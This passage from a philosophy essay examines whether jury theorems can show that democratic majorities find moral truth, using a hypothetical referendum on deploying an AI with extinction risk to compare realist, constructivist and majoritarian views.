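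If we are 90% confident that the voters' competence is 0.55, the result multiplies the odds by about 8. A larger majority would raise this figure, but never above 9, because the prior odds that the voters were competent were only nine to one. For someone who initially thought the two options equally likely to be right, even a landslide can't make the winning option more credible than the claim that the voters are competent.

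### The argument from disagreement between democracies

Critics of epistemic democracy can use another test of moral competence, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Different democracies vote on the same moral questions, so critics can check whether the results agree.

1. If moral realism is true, moral facts do not depend on what people believe, so they do not change from year to year or differ from country to country.
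2. If the conditions of the jury theorem hold in democracies, nearly all of their decisions are correct.
3. Democracies that are nearly always correct about the same facts nearly always agree with one another.
4. Real democracies often disagree. Some parliaments have legalised same-sex marriage, active euthanasia or certain drugs while others have refused, and economic policy often changes direction when a new government takes office.
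5. So, if moral realism is true, at least one condition of the theorem does not hold in real democracies.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on which parliaments are right. If euthanasia should be legal everywhere or nowhere, a parliament that permits it and one that forbids it can't both be right. The argument is also a fair test of Goodin and Spiekermann's position, since they claim that the theorem's conditions often hold in actual democracies, not only in ideal ones.

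Still, the members of these parliaments are not necessarily bad at moral questions. If two parliaments are each correct with probability q and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The table applies this formula to several imaginary parliaments.

| Parliament | Chance that its majority is correct | Chance that two such parliaments agree |
|---|---|---|
| 601 independent members, competence 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
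| 601 independent members, competence 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 601 members who each follow one of 11 equal factions, whose leaders have competence 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| A coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 601 independent members, competence 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Parliaments whose members have a competence of 0.45 agree with each other just as often as parliaments whose members have a competence of 0.55, but on the wrong answer. Frequent disagreement between parliaments is therefore evidence that their decisions are not much better or worse than random. It is not evidence that their members are worse than random, because that would produce agreement too.

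The members may even be better than random. With a competence of 0.51, they satisfy the theorem's condition, but a parliament of 601 is too small for such a slight advantage to have much effect. With a competence of 0.55, they could still disagree frequently if they voted in blocs, because a parliament that follows eleven leaders is no more reliable than a committee of eleven. Most parliaments have parties that tell their members how to vote. Correlated error therefore seems at least as good an explanation of the disagreement as moral incompetence, and a free vote would help with correlated error but not with incompetence.

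Legislators who want to be re-elected may also vote for what is popular rather than what they think is right. This violates the condition that voters are sincere, and we can't infer from it how well they would do if they were. A public referendum on AI would avoid party discipline and re-election pressure, although shared news sources could still lead many voters to make the same mistake.

The disagreement might also be about non-moral facts. Two parliaments that both want to reduce suffering may pass different drug laws because they disagree about whether prohibition reduces drug use. One of them is then making a factual mistake rather than a moral one. The imaginary vote between Ann and Ben avoids this complication because everyone agrees on the non-moral facts, which is rare in real votes.

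### Can a realist explain the disagreement away?

Democracies may come to agree in time, but agreement would not show that their majorities were right. Most democracies are young compared with other forms of government, and more countries allow same-sex marriage now than a generation ago. Marriage may be a special case, because it is much harder to find a common trend in welfare spending or market regulation. In the past decade, many democracies have also moved towards stricter immigration rules and more protection against foreign trade. Many people who call the spread of same-sex marriage progress would call this decline. They use their own moral views to tell progress from decline, so they can't also use a common trend as independent evidence that majorities find the moral truth.

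A realist can also reply that the right law depends on a country's circumstances. Higher public spending might be right for a rich country with a stagnant economy and wrong for one deep in debt. Legalising same-sex marriage might provoke a dangerous backlash in one place and none in another. Two democracies could then pass opposite laws and both be right, though neither law would be right just because voters believed it was.

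The right law must sometimes depend on a country's circumstances, but this probably does not explain most of the disagreement. Utilitarians, who judge a law by how far it satisfies everyone's interests and preferences, are more willing than most to let the right answer vary with circumstances. Yet they seldom recommend opposite laws on abortion or euthanasia for different countries, because the people directly affected have so much at stake everywhere. If members of the British Parliament and the US Congress traded places for good, after living in each other's countries long enough to know them well, the British members would probably spend more on American health care and shorten American prison sentences, even though America's circumstances had not changed. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, many differences in policy come from differences between the legislators.

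Public acceptance is a less obvious kind of circumstance. If it is valuable for people to live under laws they accept, a law's popularity is a moral reason to pass it, and that reason will be stronger in some countries than in others. This might justify small differences between countries' laws. It is less likely to justify permitting euthanasia in one country and imprisoning doctors for it in another, because popularity does not normally excuse a serious injustice. A realist who said that popularity always outweighed everything else would be close to moral majoritarianism.

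Someone might defend the more modest claim that democracies are right more often than other governments. The argument from disagreement is weaker against this claim, because two governments that are each right 60% of the time would still disagree in 48% of cases, even though each does better than one that is right half the time. Democracies also do seem to disagree with one another less than dictatorships do. But being right more often than other governments gives the losing side in a vote much less reason to change its mind than the near certainty the jury theorem seemed to offer.

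### What do people think about human extinction?

For the vote on AI, the relevant skill is judging how much the loss of future generations matters. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports experiments on what people believe about this. The main experiment used three outcomes adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and a catastrophe that kills everyone.

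Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked them which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and everyone dying. Someone who counts only deaths, as Ann might, would choose the first, because it adds four times as many deaths as the second. Someone who cares a lot about future generations would choose the second, since humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe. Schubert and colleagues say that people who choose the second find extinction "uniquely bad".

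They also gave some participants one of four other versions of the question. One replaced humans with zebras, and another had the catastrophe make people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long and almost perfect future for humanity if it survived. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

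| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Almost perfect future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855, and the student one 196. The fourth sample had 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. In the two public samples, every difference from the original version was statistically significant except the effect of sterility in the United States.

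We could read competence from these percentages if we knew whether extinction is uniquely bad. If it is, the British participants had a competence of 0.23 on the original question, and a majority vote among many people like them would almost certainly be wrong. If it is not, their competence was 0.77, and the vote would almost certainly be right.

The version with the almost perfect future reverses the majority, but it also gives people new information about what extinction would destroy, so the majority could be right both times. The reminder is a better test because it adds much less information. It points out that humanity could recover if some people survived and could then go on to a long future, which participants could have worked out for themselves. It still doubled the British percentage to one half, the level that random choice would produce.

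Schubert and colleagues suggest that many people neglect the long term until someone mentions it, and that more might find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected carefully. In support, they report that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures the tendency to resist a tempting first answer, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. A realist could take this as evidence for Ben's view.

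This is fairly weak evidence. A person's first answer to a puzzle can be demonstrably wrong, but we do not know that resisting a first answer improves judgments about extinction. The reminder also pointed in only one direction. No version asked participants to remember the suffering of the people killed, and doing so might have lowered the percentage again. If both reminders changed people's answers, we would need some other reason to trust one set of answers over the other.

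*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) compared Americans with Chinese people. In both countries, about 70% said extinction within the next century would be bad, and most of the rest said neither good nor bad. The study also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. These figures differ in kind from Ann and Ben's risk thresholds because the question was about public priorities and offered no benefits in return for the risk.

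A realist could explain the similarity between the two countries by saying that people in both detected the same moral fact, but a shared bias or similar lives and interests would produce similar answers too. The samples were also small (185 Americans and 143 Chinese participants), so the failure to find a significant difference is not strong evidence that the two publics agree.

The American answers do contain one kind of error, inconsistency. When asked directly, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But 71% thought the risk would have to be higher than they believed it was before reducing it should be the highest priority. These percentages add up to 134%, so at least a third of the participants must have given both answers.

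Taken literally, the two answers are inconsistent. Whichever is correct, anyone who gave both was right once and wrong once, which is no better than chance. Some of them may have meant only that preventing extinction is very important when they agreed that it should come first. In a later survey of 251 Americans, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth out of eight public issues by average rank, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

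Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's minds in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people. They said preventing human extinction should come first once its likelihood reached a median of 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. But they were no more willing than the control group to put preventing extinction ahead of issues such as healthcare and education.

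In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the likelihood of an outcome by its value, as the formula for Ann's and Ben's thresholds does. Most got the practice questions right, but the training had no detectable effect on the priority they gave to preventing extinction. This could mean that people's priorities are hard to change, that participants could not apply the lesson to extinction, or that they already reasoned in roughly this way. The result would show poor moral judgment only if the lesson was the correct way to think about extinction. Coleman and colleagues use this method as a benchmark but acknowledge others, such as precautionary principles.

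### Marking the answers without an answer key

Experiments like these can show what people think about extinction, what changes their minds, and whether they are consistent. To measure the accuracy of people's answers, researchers would already have to know how bad extinction is, in which case nobody would need a vote to find out.

Williams compares this problem to one in the history of chemistry. Chemists needed an accurate thermometer to measure the temperature of water, but they needed to know the water's temperature to check that a thermometer was accurate. Similarly, we need to know that an election was reliable before we can trust its result, but we need to know the right result before we can check that the election was reliable. Williams considers several ways out of this circle.

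The most popular approach among defenders of epistemic democracy is to examine the voters rather than the decision. If voters are well informed and think for themselves, perhaps we can trust what they decide. Williams replies that we can't tell whether voters are good enough without knowing which decisions are right. His example is the false claims made during the 2016 British referendum on European Union membership. If many voters believed them, that is a reason to doubt the result, but the majority might have been right anyway, or the false claims might have cancelled out some other mistake.

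Williams also discusses a statistical study by William Berger and Adam Sales, which found that American voters since 1980 have usually chosen the presidential candidate who was better for economic growth. This is useful evidence about their economic judgment, but unless growth mattered most in those elections, it doesn't show that they chose the right candidate. A test of what voters know about AI would have the same limitation. Ann and Ben agree on every fact, so both would get full marks, but at least one of them would still be wrong about how much future people matter. Williams warns that even if all the experts agreed on the facts, they might all get the values wrong.

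Another approach is to begin with cases where the right answer is obvious. Estlund has proposed checking whether democracies avoid what he calls "primary bads", such as famine and genocide, and taking success there as a sign that they do well on other matters. Williams objects that people disagree about which events belong on the list, and that voters might take more care over a possible famine than over anything else. Extinction illustrates his second point. Most people can see that it would be bad, but that is little evidence that they would be right about whether a 5% risk of it is worth ten extra years of life, which is the question in a vote on deployment.

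Chemists escaped from their circle gradually. They began by feeling that some things were hotter than others, noticed that fluids expanded as they got hotter to the touch, and used this to build instruments. They took the boiling point of water as a fixed point until better measurements showed that it varied, then switched to the temperature of steam. They couldn't check the temperature or the thermometer independently, but they could use their beliefs about each to correct their beliefs about the other until the two were consistent. Williams thinks the same method is also the most promising way to assess democracies.

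A realist thinking about the AI vote might start with a moral judgment that almost everyone now accepts, such as that slavery is wrong, and ask how some people came to see it when majorities around them did not. If they saw it because they took seriously the interests of people whom others ignored, that would be some reason to trust voters who do the same for future generations, and so to side with Ben. Ann could reply that enslaved people existed and suffered, whereas the future people Ben worries about will never exist if humanity dies out, and so will never suffer from not existing. The history of abolition can't settle whether that difference matters, but it gives Ann and Ben something to argue about besides their first reactions.

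The method has a particular drawback for robust realists. It aims to make our beliefs about moral questions fit our beliefs about who judges them well, and Williams accepts that we may not be able to tell whether the resulting beliefs are true. If moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks, even a perfectly coherent set of beliefs could be false. Voters who hear that elections are unreliable may also stop trying to vote well. Chemists did not have this practical problem, because a thermometer works equally well whether or not people trust it.

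### What if neither option is better?

Even if moral realism is true, some choices may have no correct answer for voters to find. Goodin and Spiekermann define the correct choice as the best option on the ballot, but this standard works only when one option is better than the other.

Two options might be equally good, but exact ties are rare, and any small improvement to one option would break them. If deployment and holding back were exactly equal, then adding one day of life to the benefits of deployment would make it better. Many people would find that hard to believe. They may be unable to say whether longer lives for the living outweigh the loss of all future generations, and one more day may not help them decide. This suggests that the options were never equal, even though neither was better.

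Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. One possibility is that the options are incomparable, because there is no common scale for weighing them. Ruth Chang has argued that some options are instead "on a par", meaning that we can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equal. John Broome explains many such cases by vagueness. Just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, there may be no exact point at which one option becomes better than another.

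The formula for the risk threshold shows how vagueness could affect a vote on AI. Ann thinks that extinction would cost each living person 40 years, and Ben thinks future generations make the loss 100 times larger. Suppose that both are wrong, because the moral facts settle only that Ann's figure should be multiplied by at least 2 and at most 20. With a gain of 10 years, the threshold is then about 11% if we multiply by 2 and about 1.2% if we multiply by 20.

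If the risk is 0.5%, deployment is better whichever number we use, and if it is 15%, holding back is better. A jury theorem could apply in either case if voters were competent. At a risk of 5%, some of the permitted numbers favour deployment and others favour holding back, so neither option is correct and the voters' competence is undefined. The limits of 2 and 20 are made up, and if the weight of future people is vague, these limits are probably vague too. But a realist who believes in some vagueness of this kind has to give up on moral votes only in close cases, which are usually the ones that people most want a vote to settle.

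If the problem is incomparability, it might help to add a third option to the ballot, "Neither is better". That would then be the correct answer, and versions of the jury theorem cover votes among several options, provided each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other option. This works less well if the problem is vagueness. On Broome's view, it may be neither true nor false that deployment is better. In that case it is not true that neither option is better, so the third answer is not correct either.

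Some philosophers hold that even vague words have sharp boundaries, which nobody can know. On their view, deployment would become wrong at an exact level of risk, so one side of the vote would always be right, except in exact ties. But voters could hardly tell which side of an unknowable line a close case fell on, so their competence in such cases would be about one half.

These possibilities also weaken the argument from disagreement between democracies. If two drug policies are incomparable, one parliament can adopt the first and another the second without either making a mistake. A realist who explains the disagreement this way defends the voters' competence, but also accepts that on those questions there was no better option for a majority to find.

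## Can moral truths that people construct be what a majority tracks?

On a realist view, a majority can track moral truth only if voters can discover moral facts that nobody made. Tracking moral truth looks easier on a constructivist view, because people are more likely to know about something that people like them constructed. But if voters construct the moral truth by voting, they cannot get it wrong, and we learn nothing by applying a jury theorem to them. Constructivism therefore helps only if the moral truth is close enough to voters' attitudes for them to find it but still separate enough from their votes that they can be wrong about it.

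### When does the constructing have to stop?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and Spiekermann write that a jury theorem can apply to a constructed moral fact "as long as the construction predates decision-making". Suppose a village has an old custom about who may graze sheep on the common, and nine villagers vote on whether it allows a newcomer to graze sheep there. Their ancestors made the custom, but the nine can still be wrong about what it allows.

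The nine could not misread the village's custom if the village had agreed that the custom is whatever the nine decide. They would also have no fixed custom to track if their discussion persuaded the village to change it while they talked. Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition excludes both cases.

Whether the fact depends on the vote matters more than which comes first. A panel can vote on whether it will rain tomorrow, because its vote won't affect the weather. The order is still a useful guide, since a vote cannot change what has already happened.

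### What would people agree to under ideal conditions?

Some constructivists appeal to a hypothetical agreement. Two American philosophers, John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, made proposals of this kind. Rawls proposed that the principles of a just society are the ones people would choose if they did not know their own place in it, such as whether they would be rich or poor. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. We can read both proposals as constructivist, because each ties moral truth to what people would accept under certain conditions.

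An imaginary agreement easily meets the timing condition, because what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance" doesn't change when real people vote.

It is less clear that the agreement would settle the dispute between Ann and Ben. If the people behind the veil knew that they were all alive today, but not how old or healthy they were, deployment would offer each of them the favourable odds that Ann calculated, so they might accept the 5% risk unless they were very cautious. If they could instead belong to any generation, they would have more reason to side with Ben.

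Scanlon's test raises a similar difficulty. A dying patient could object to a rule that denies her a possible cure, and a healthy child could object to a 5% risk of death. But if humanity dies out, later generations will never exist, and it is unclear whether people who never exist can object. On both philosophers' views, we have to decide whether future people count before we can work out what people would agree to.

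Rawls came to avoid calling political judgments "true". In a passage that Jay quotes in *Keeping Truth Safe From Democracy* (2009), he says that his political liberalism doesn't apply the concept of moral truth to its own political judgments, but evaluates them as reasonable or unreasonable. A jury theorem could use "reasonable" as its standard of correctness, but Ann's and Ben's opposing votes might both be reasonable, and then the ballot would have no single correct side.

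If the agreement does favour one side, real voters may be bad at predicting it. Unlike people behind the veil, they know whether they are ill, and someone who is dying may vote to deploy for that reason alone. A constructivist can detect this kind of error more easily than a realist, who needs some independent knowledge of moral facts to show that impartial voters are better at finding them. For a follower of Rawls, impartiality is part of what makes an answer correct, so a vote that would change if the voter forgot her own age and health is suspect by definition. Researchers could ask people what they would choose if they didn't know their own age or health, and compare the answers with their votes. A large gap would be a good reason to distrust the result, though a close match would not prove that voters are competent.

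### What do the community's norms recommend?

Conventionalism ties moral truth to attitudes people actually have. Goodin and Spiekermann locate a community's moral norms in the reflective attitudes its members generally hold. They think this view would be enough to make jury theorems relevant to politics.

Members of a community have usually grown up with its norms, so they should do better than chance at judging what those norms recommend. A realist worries that people with the same upbringing share the same mistakes, but for a conventionalist their common upbringing helps create the facts they are trying to find. They can still be wrong about what their neighbours think. If most people privately dislike a custom and nobody says so, everyone may believe it has wide support.

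Voters may know their community's norms and still be unable to answer the question on the ballot. A country may have one norm against endangering people needlessly and another in favour of curing the sick. The first counts against deployment and the second in favour, so under conventionalism the question has an answer only if the community also has a settled view about how to weigh them.

It also requires fairly broad agreement, and people seldom vote on something they broadly agree about. They may vote if they share values but disagree about the facts, or about how those values apply to a new case. A conventionalist can then say that one side is mistaken. But if 60% of voters share Ann's values and 40% share Ben's, they disagree about the values themselves, and there may be no prevailing norm for the majority to find.

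### What if the majority's own view is the standard?

Moral majoritarianism avoids this problem because the correct decision only has to be correct from the point of view of most members. Suppose a community has a million adults, and each sincerely votes for the option that is correct from his or her own point of view. If 520,000 of them vote to deploy, then deployment is correct from the point of view of most members, which is all that "correct" means here. The vote cannot be mistaken, however ignorant or prejudiced the voters are. (This assumes that voters can tell what follows from their own values, which is a separate problem.)

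The majority of those voting can be wrong only if some members don't vote. Suppose the community picks 1,000 people at random to decide. Each has a 52% chance of favouring deployment, simply because 52% of the community does. The sample's majority will match the community's about 90% of the time. The table shows how this figure depends on the size of the majority and of the sample, using odd sample sizes to avoid ties.

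| Share of the community on the majority side | Sample of 101 | Sample of 1,001 | Sample of 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 52% | 0.66 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |
| 55% | 0.84 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 60% | 0.98 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The calculation is the same as in Condorcet's theorem, but its two premises are now easy to satisfy. A randomly chosen voter's competence is the share of people on the majority side, which always exceeds one half. Random selection makes the votes independent even if everyone has read the same newspapers, because the newspapers' effect on opinion is already included in what counts as correct.

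Shared evidence usually limits how reliable a large group can become, but Dietrich and Spiekermann say there may be an exception when each person brings new, independent evidence, as when doctors run separate tests on one patient. Random sampling fits this exception unusually well because each new person's opinion is part of the fact the sample is meant to reveal, so each vote adds evidence until everyone has voted.

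People choose whether to vote in a referendum, so those who vote are not a random sample of the population. Suppose 52% of a country favours deployment and 48% favours holding back, but turnout is 60% in the first group and 66% in the second. Holding back then wins with 50.4% of the vote. If turnout follows the same pattern in a larger country, the wrong result is even more likely there.

Ben might object that the community includes future generations, so everyone alive today is only a sample of it, and far from a random one. He could then call the majority wrong. But the number of future members depends partly on the decision, since there will be none if deployment ends in extinction. Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition excludes a standard that changes with the decision in this way.

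The standard also changes whenever opinion does. If a campaign turns a 52% majority for deployment into a 52% majority against it, holding back becomes the correct choice. A large random sample can show which side has the majority on a given day, but so could a good opinion poll. Neither gives Ben any reason to think he was wrong about the importance of future people.

### What if voters are answering different questions?

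Voters marking the same ballot may be answering different questions. In a vote on deployment, one voter may choose what her community's values recommend, and another may choose what would be best for himself. Others may follow their conscience, their party or their view of the common good. Members of parliament also differ in this way, and some try to vote as most of their constituents would.

Critics of epistemic democracy use this variety to argue that conventionalism cannot support a jury theorem. The theorem requires voters to answer the same question sincerely and competently. A woman who follows her conscience is sincere, but she isn't trying to report the prevailing norms and may not be good at it. A politician who has studied the norms for years may be highly competent and still vote with his party. Voters may therefore seldom be both competent and sincere.

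The critics make the same objection to moral majoritarianism applied to votes by representatives, many of whom do not try to vote for what most citizens want. The objection is weaker in a referendum, where a majoritarian wants voters to follow their own point of view. But a referendum can go wrong when people try to vote with the majority instead. If 60% of people favour holding back but most of them wrongly believe deployment is more popular, enough of them might vote for deployment to make it win.

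The philosopher Jonathan Wolff named this difficulty in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994), and Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells his example. We can apply its figures to AI. Suppose deployment is in the interest of 40% of voters, and holding back is in the interest of the other 60%. In both groups, 80% believe that holding back serves the common good, and 20% believe that deployment does. The first group votes for its own interest, so all 40% choose deployment. The second group votes for the common good, so a fifth of its members, or 12% of the electorate, also choose deployment. Deployment wins with 52%, although it is in the interest of a minority and only 20% of voters believe it serves the common good.

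If holding back really is best for everyone, the voters' average competence is 0.48, and a larger electorate would be even more likely to choose wrongly. But the example depends on nearly everyone in the first group voting selfishly, because deployment would lose if more than one in sixteen of them voted for what they saw as the common good.

Mixed motives also reduce the majority's accuracy less when they are unrelated to the correct answer. In a two-option vote, a voter who ignores the community's norms will still match them half the time, unless something biases her toward one option. Suppose 40% of voters try to follow the norms and have a 0.6 chance of matching them, while the other 60% vote for unrelated reasons and match them half the time. Their average competence, meaning their average chance of matching the norms, is 0.54. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the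 majority in a very large group can be almost certain to be right even when voters are competent only on average.

The critics therefore need to show that voters' motives push votes away from the correct option, as self-interest does in Wolff's example, or make people vote in blocs, as party loyalty does. Showing that the motives differ is not enough. Conscience seems more likely to push votes toward the correct option than away from it, because people learn much of what they think about right and wrong from the community whose norms determine which option is correct.

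### Can the majority still be wrong?

Conventionalism and moral majoritarianism leave little room for criticising a majority. Fuerstein (2019), in *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth*, cites Pew Research Center figures showing that Americans opposed same-sex marriage by 60% to 31% in 2004 and supported it by 61% to 31% in 2019. A moral majoritarian has to say that banning it was correct in 2004 and incorrect by 2019. On this view, campaigners who called the ban unjust in 2004 were mistaken. Majoritarians who support same-sex marriage must also accept that a ban is correct in any other country where most people want one.

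Under majoritarianism, reformers can still complain that a law is out of date or that a parliament has misjudged public opinion. But they often mean that the public itself is wrong. Goodin and Spiekermann add that the majority must be constrained to keep it from becoming tyrannical. Reformers can use these constraints to criticize the public only if the constraints are correct for some reason other than that the majority accepts them. In that case, majoritarianism is not the whole truth about morality, and its defenders need another account of where the constraints come from.

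Constructivists who appeal to ideal conditions have a better reply. Fuerstein points out that opposition to same-sex marriage rested partly on false beliefs, such as that the children of same-sex couples were at risk. If the correct policy in 2004 was the one Americans would have favoured with accurate information and careful thought, the majority could have been wrong that year and the campaigners right.

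These constructivists can also answer part of the objection about mixed motives. People looked for water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H₂O. Voters who sincerely ask what is right may similarly be looking for what they would accept under better conditions, even if they have never thought of it that way. This answer doesn't cover voters who aren't asking what is right.

The more the imaginary voters differ from real ones, however, the less reason we have to think that real voters can predict what they would choose. A modest ideal reduces this problem, such as defining the correct option as the one most of the community would favour after a week of learning and discussion. A random sample of 1,000 people could do this and then vote. If 52% of the whole community would favour an option after such a week, a majority of the sample would choose it about 90% of the time, provided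 that the discussion did not make its members vote alike. If they sat at 51 tables, and everyone at each table ended up agreeing with one random member, the vote would be only as reliable as one by 51 independent voters, which would be right about 61% of the time.

### Could a few shared values be enough?

A standard might also consist only of values that almost everyone already holds. Estlund's "primary bads" are war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. He thinks anyone with a reasonable view would recognise them as serious harms. We can therefore count it as a success when a democracy avoids them, even if we disagree about what a good society is.

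Jay argues that this approach does not need controversial moral facts, because it deals with truths about what we must do to achieve our aims. Whether a grain reserve would prevent a famine is a factual question, even if there are no facts about value. Jay grants that deciding which aims we should have involves difficult value judgments.

"Political cognitivism", as the political theorist Hélène Landemore uses the term, is the view that some political questions have right answers that a political procedure can at least approximate. In the weak version, a decision is good as long as it avoids major harms, while the strong version uses a fuller standard. She also distinguishes a universal version from a culturalist one, in which the right answer depends on the culture. A culturalist who uses the fuller standard is close to being a conventionalist and needs the same settled norms. The weak version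 is safer, because people are more likely to agree about major harms than about everything a good decision should achieve.

Kiik (2023), in *Knowledge and Democracy*, defends the weak version and follows Landemore in treating the preservation of human life, other things being equal, as a basic value. Kiik argues that theorists of democracy may take such values for granted. Someone who questions whether avoiding famine and genocide is good has only a "paper doubt", Charles Sanders Peirce's phrase for a doubt that people can write down but don't have. This argument shows at most that people share these values, not that the values are true. But if people share them before a vote, the values can serve as the standard that a jury theorem requires. Kiik suspects that democracies both assume such values and produce them. Only values that people already hold can be the standard for a particular vote.

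Estlund's list doesn't include extinction, but anyone who recognises epidemics and genocide as serious harms should recognise extinction as one too. Voters could therefore be right or wrong about which of two safety tests is more likely to prevent it. If two systems offer the same benefits, but one carries a 3% risk of extinction and the other a 5% risk, Ann and Ben will both choose the first. Even someone who thinks extinction is neither good nor bad has no reason to prefer the second.

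The vote on whether to deploy at all is different because deployment creates a risk of extinction but may also cure diseases that would otherwise kill people. A shared wish to preserve human life gives reasons both for and against deploying, and a list of serious harms doesn't settle how to weigh a small chance of causing one against a large chance of preventing another. A community could decide to avoid extinction no matter what it gives up, but that is a far stronger commitment than the common belief that extinction would be bad, because it would require refusing even a one in a billion risk.

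A thin standard still works when the risk is below both Ann's and Ben's thresholds or above both. When the risk falls between their thresholds, voters need a standard that specifies how much future people count.

Landemore's examples avoid this difficulty. She argues that a group whose members think differently from one another can solve problems better than a group of experts. Fuerstein notes that her central example is a community trying to reduce muggings on a bridge. Everyone there wants fewer muggings, so the example leaves out the conflicts of value that make many political questions hard.

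Critics of Landemore argue that such conflicts can also stop a group from finding good solutions. In her model, members take turns improving on the best proposal so far, and the variety of their ideas keeps the search going. Suppose someone suggests a better safety test that costs nothing and delays nobody, and Ann and Ben both accept it. Someone else then suggests waiting ten years to reduce the risk further, which Ben considers an improvement and Ann does not. If they can't agree, the search may end before they have found the best plan by either person's values. The critics think this gives experts an advantage, because they expect each expert to have got further alone before disagreement stops the group.

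Ann and Ben could vote on which proposal to pursue, but a wrong choice early on might keep them from ever reaching the best plan. They would also need to know what "wrong" means when their values differ. Diverse thinking can help people find a better way to reach a goal, but it doesn't make one of two competing goals correct.

### Dewey's standard of lasting satisfaction

The American philosopher John Dewey treated conflicts of value as open to inquiry without assuming that the correct answer already exists. According to Fuerstein, Dewey thought that a moral claim is a hypothesis about whether people would find life satisfactory after a change in their practices. On this view, a political decision is correct if it produces lasting satisfaction across the citizenry that survives informed reflection. Satisfaction includes more than pleasure, since Dewey thought that freedom, fairness and community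 satisfy people in different ways.

Majorities can be wrong by this standard, because people can misjudge how they would feel after a change. Fuerstein argues that hostility to gay rights persisted partly because gay people lacked those rights. The arguments for equality had not changed since at least the 1960s, but many Americans changed their minds after living in a society where gay people were more visible and had more rights. Dewey thought that people need to live with a change, as well as hear good arguments for it, to judge it correctly. Philosophers who appeal to an ideal discussion might expect the arguments to be enough.

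This standard does not fit neatly into a jury theorem, because democratic decisions help form the attitudes that determine whether those decisions were correct. A country that legalises a practice might become content with it, while a similar country that bans it becomes content with the ban. Both choices would then be correct, so neither vote would have a single right answer. Dewey's requirement of informed reflection excludes contentment that rests on false beliefs, but it may not exclude every such case.

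A choice that risks extinction poses a more serious problem, because people cannot learn from an experiment that kills everyone. Suppose voters accept a 5% risk of extinction, the system works, and people are glad of their longer lives. If their satisfaction makes the decision correct, then deployment had a 95% chance of being correct, no matter how much weight future people deserve. But if Häggström's taxi driver jumped the drawbridge and landed safely, his passengers' relief would not show that he was right to jump.

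A follower of Dewey could judge the practice of taking such risks, rather than a single lucky outcome. A society that took a 5% risk of extinction 14 times would more likely than not be extinct, so few people would find the practice satisfactory for long. This argument does not apply to a society that intends to gamble only once. Dewey's method is more useful for decisions that people can reverse, such as a limited release of a weaker system.

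### Does any community already have norms about extinction risk from AI?

A conventionalist can call the result of a vote on deployment right or wrong only if the community already has norms that favour one side. Communities do have norms about related matters, such as that doctors should not operate on a patient who refuses. American policymakers also put a price on small risks of death when they decide how much to spend on safety. But we can't learn anything from such a price about whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, which is part of what Ann and Ben disagree about.

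People's views about extinction also seem too unstable to amount to a norm. In experiments by Schubert and colleagues, a short reminder about the long term shifted people's answers, and many of the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed gave inconsistent answers. A short reminder probably wouldn't change so many people's minds about a settled norm, such as the one against bribing judges. Neither study asked the harder question of how to weigh a chance of extinction against longer lives.

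If people construct moral truths, they would probably do much of it in the public debate before a referendum. By polling day, they might share a norm about acceptable risk that did not exist when the campaign began. That norm would exist before anyone voted, but it would still depend on the voters' own deliberation, and Dietrich and Spiekermann exclude that kind of dependence. If whatever the debate produces is correct, we cannot say that the debate helped voters find the correct answer. A separate panel that met after the debate could be right or wrong about the new norm, but in a referendum the voters make the norm themselves.

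It is also unclear which community's norms should count. Extinction would affect everyone, but a referendum usually takes place in one country. If one country's norms favoured deployment and its neighbour's favoured holding back, a conventionalist would have to call opposite votes correct in the two countries, even though both would face the same risk.

A vote might still help create a norm for later votes. Suppose a country votes to accept a risk of no more than 1%, and over the following years people come to treat that limit as binding. If they later vote to deploy a system with a 3% risk, a conventionalist can say they made a mistake. But at the first vote there was no such limit for the majority to track, so those who lost would need some other reason to accept the result.

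## What can a majority show if each voter has a truth of their own?

If the correct decision is whatever most people's values favour, a full vote will always reach it as long as everyone knows what their own values imply, but people often don't. A voter who shares Ann's values might see the word "extinction" on the ballot and vote to hold the system back, without working out that a 5% risk is well below the level she would accept. She has then chosen the wrong option by her own values, even if no option is correct for everyone.

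One version of the jury theorem allows for such mistakes. In it, each voter has their own correct answer, a voter-specific truth, and a voter's competence is the probability that they vote for that answer.

### A correct vote for Ann and another for Ben

The political scientist Nicholas Miller published this version in 1986 to answer the objection that people vote on politics because their interests conflict, so no result can be correct. Miller (1996) restates the theorem in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance* and looks for its effects in survey data. For Miller, a vote is correct if it serves the voter's "true" interest, meaning the preference the voter would have if completely informed. An election result is correct if the winning side would also have won with a completely informed electorate.

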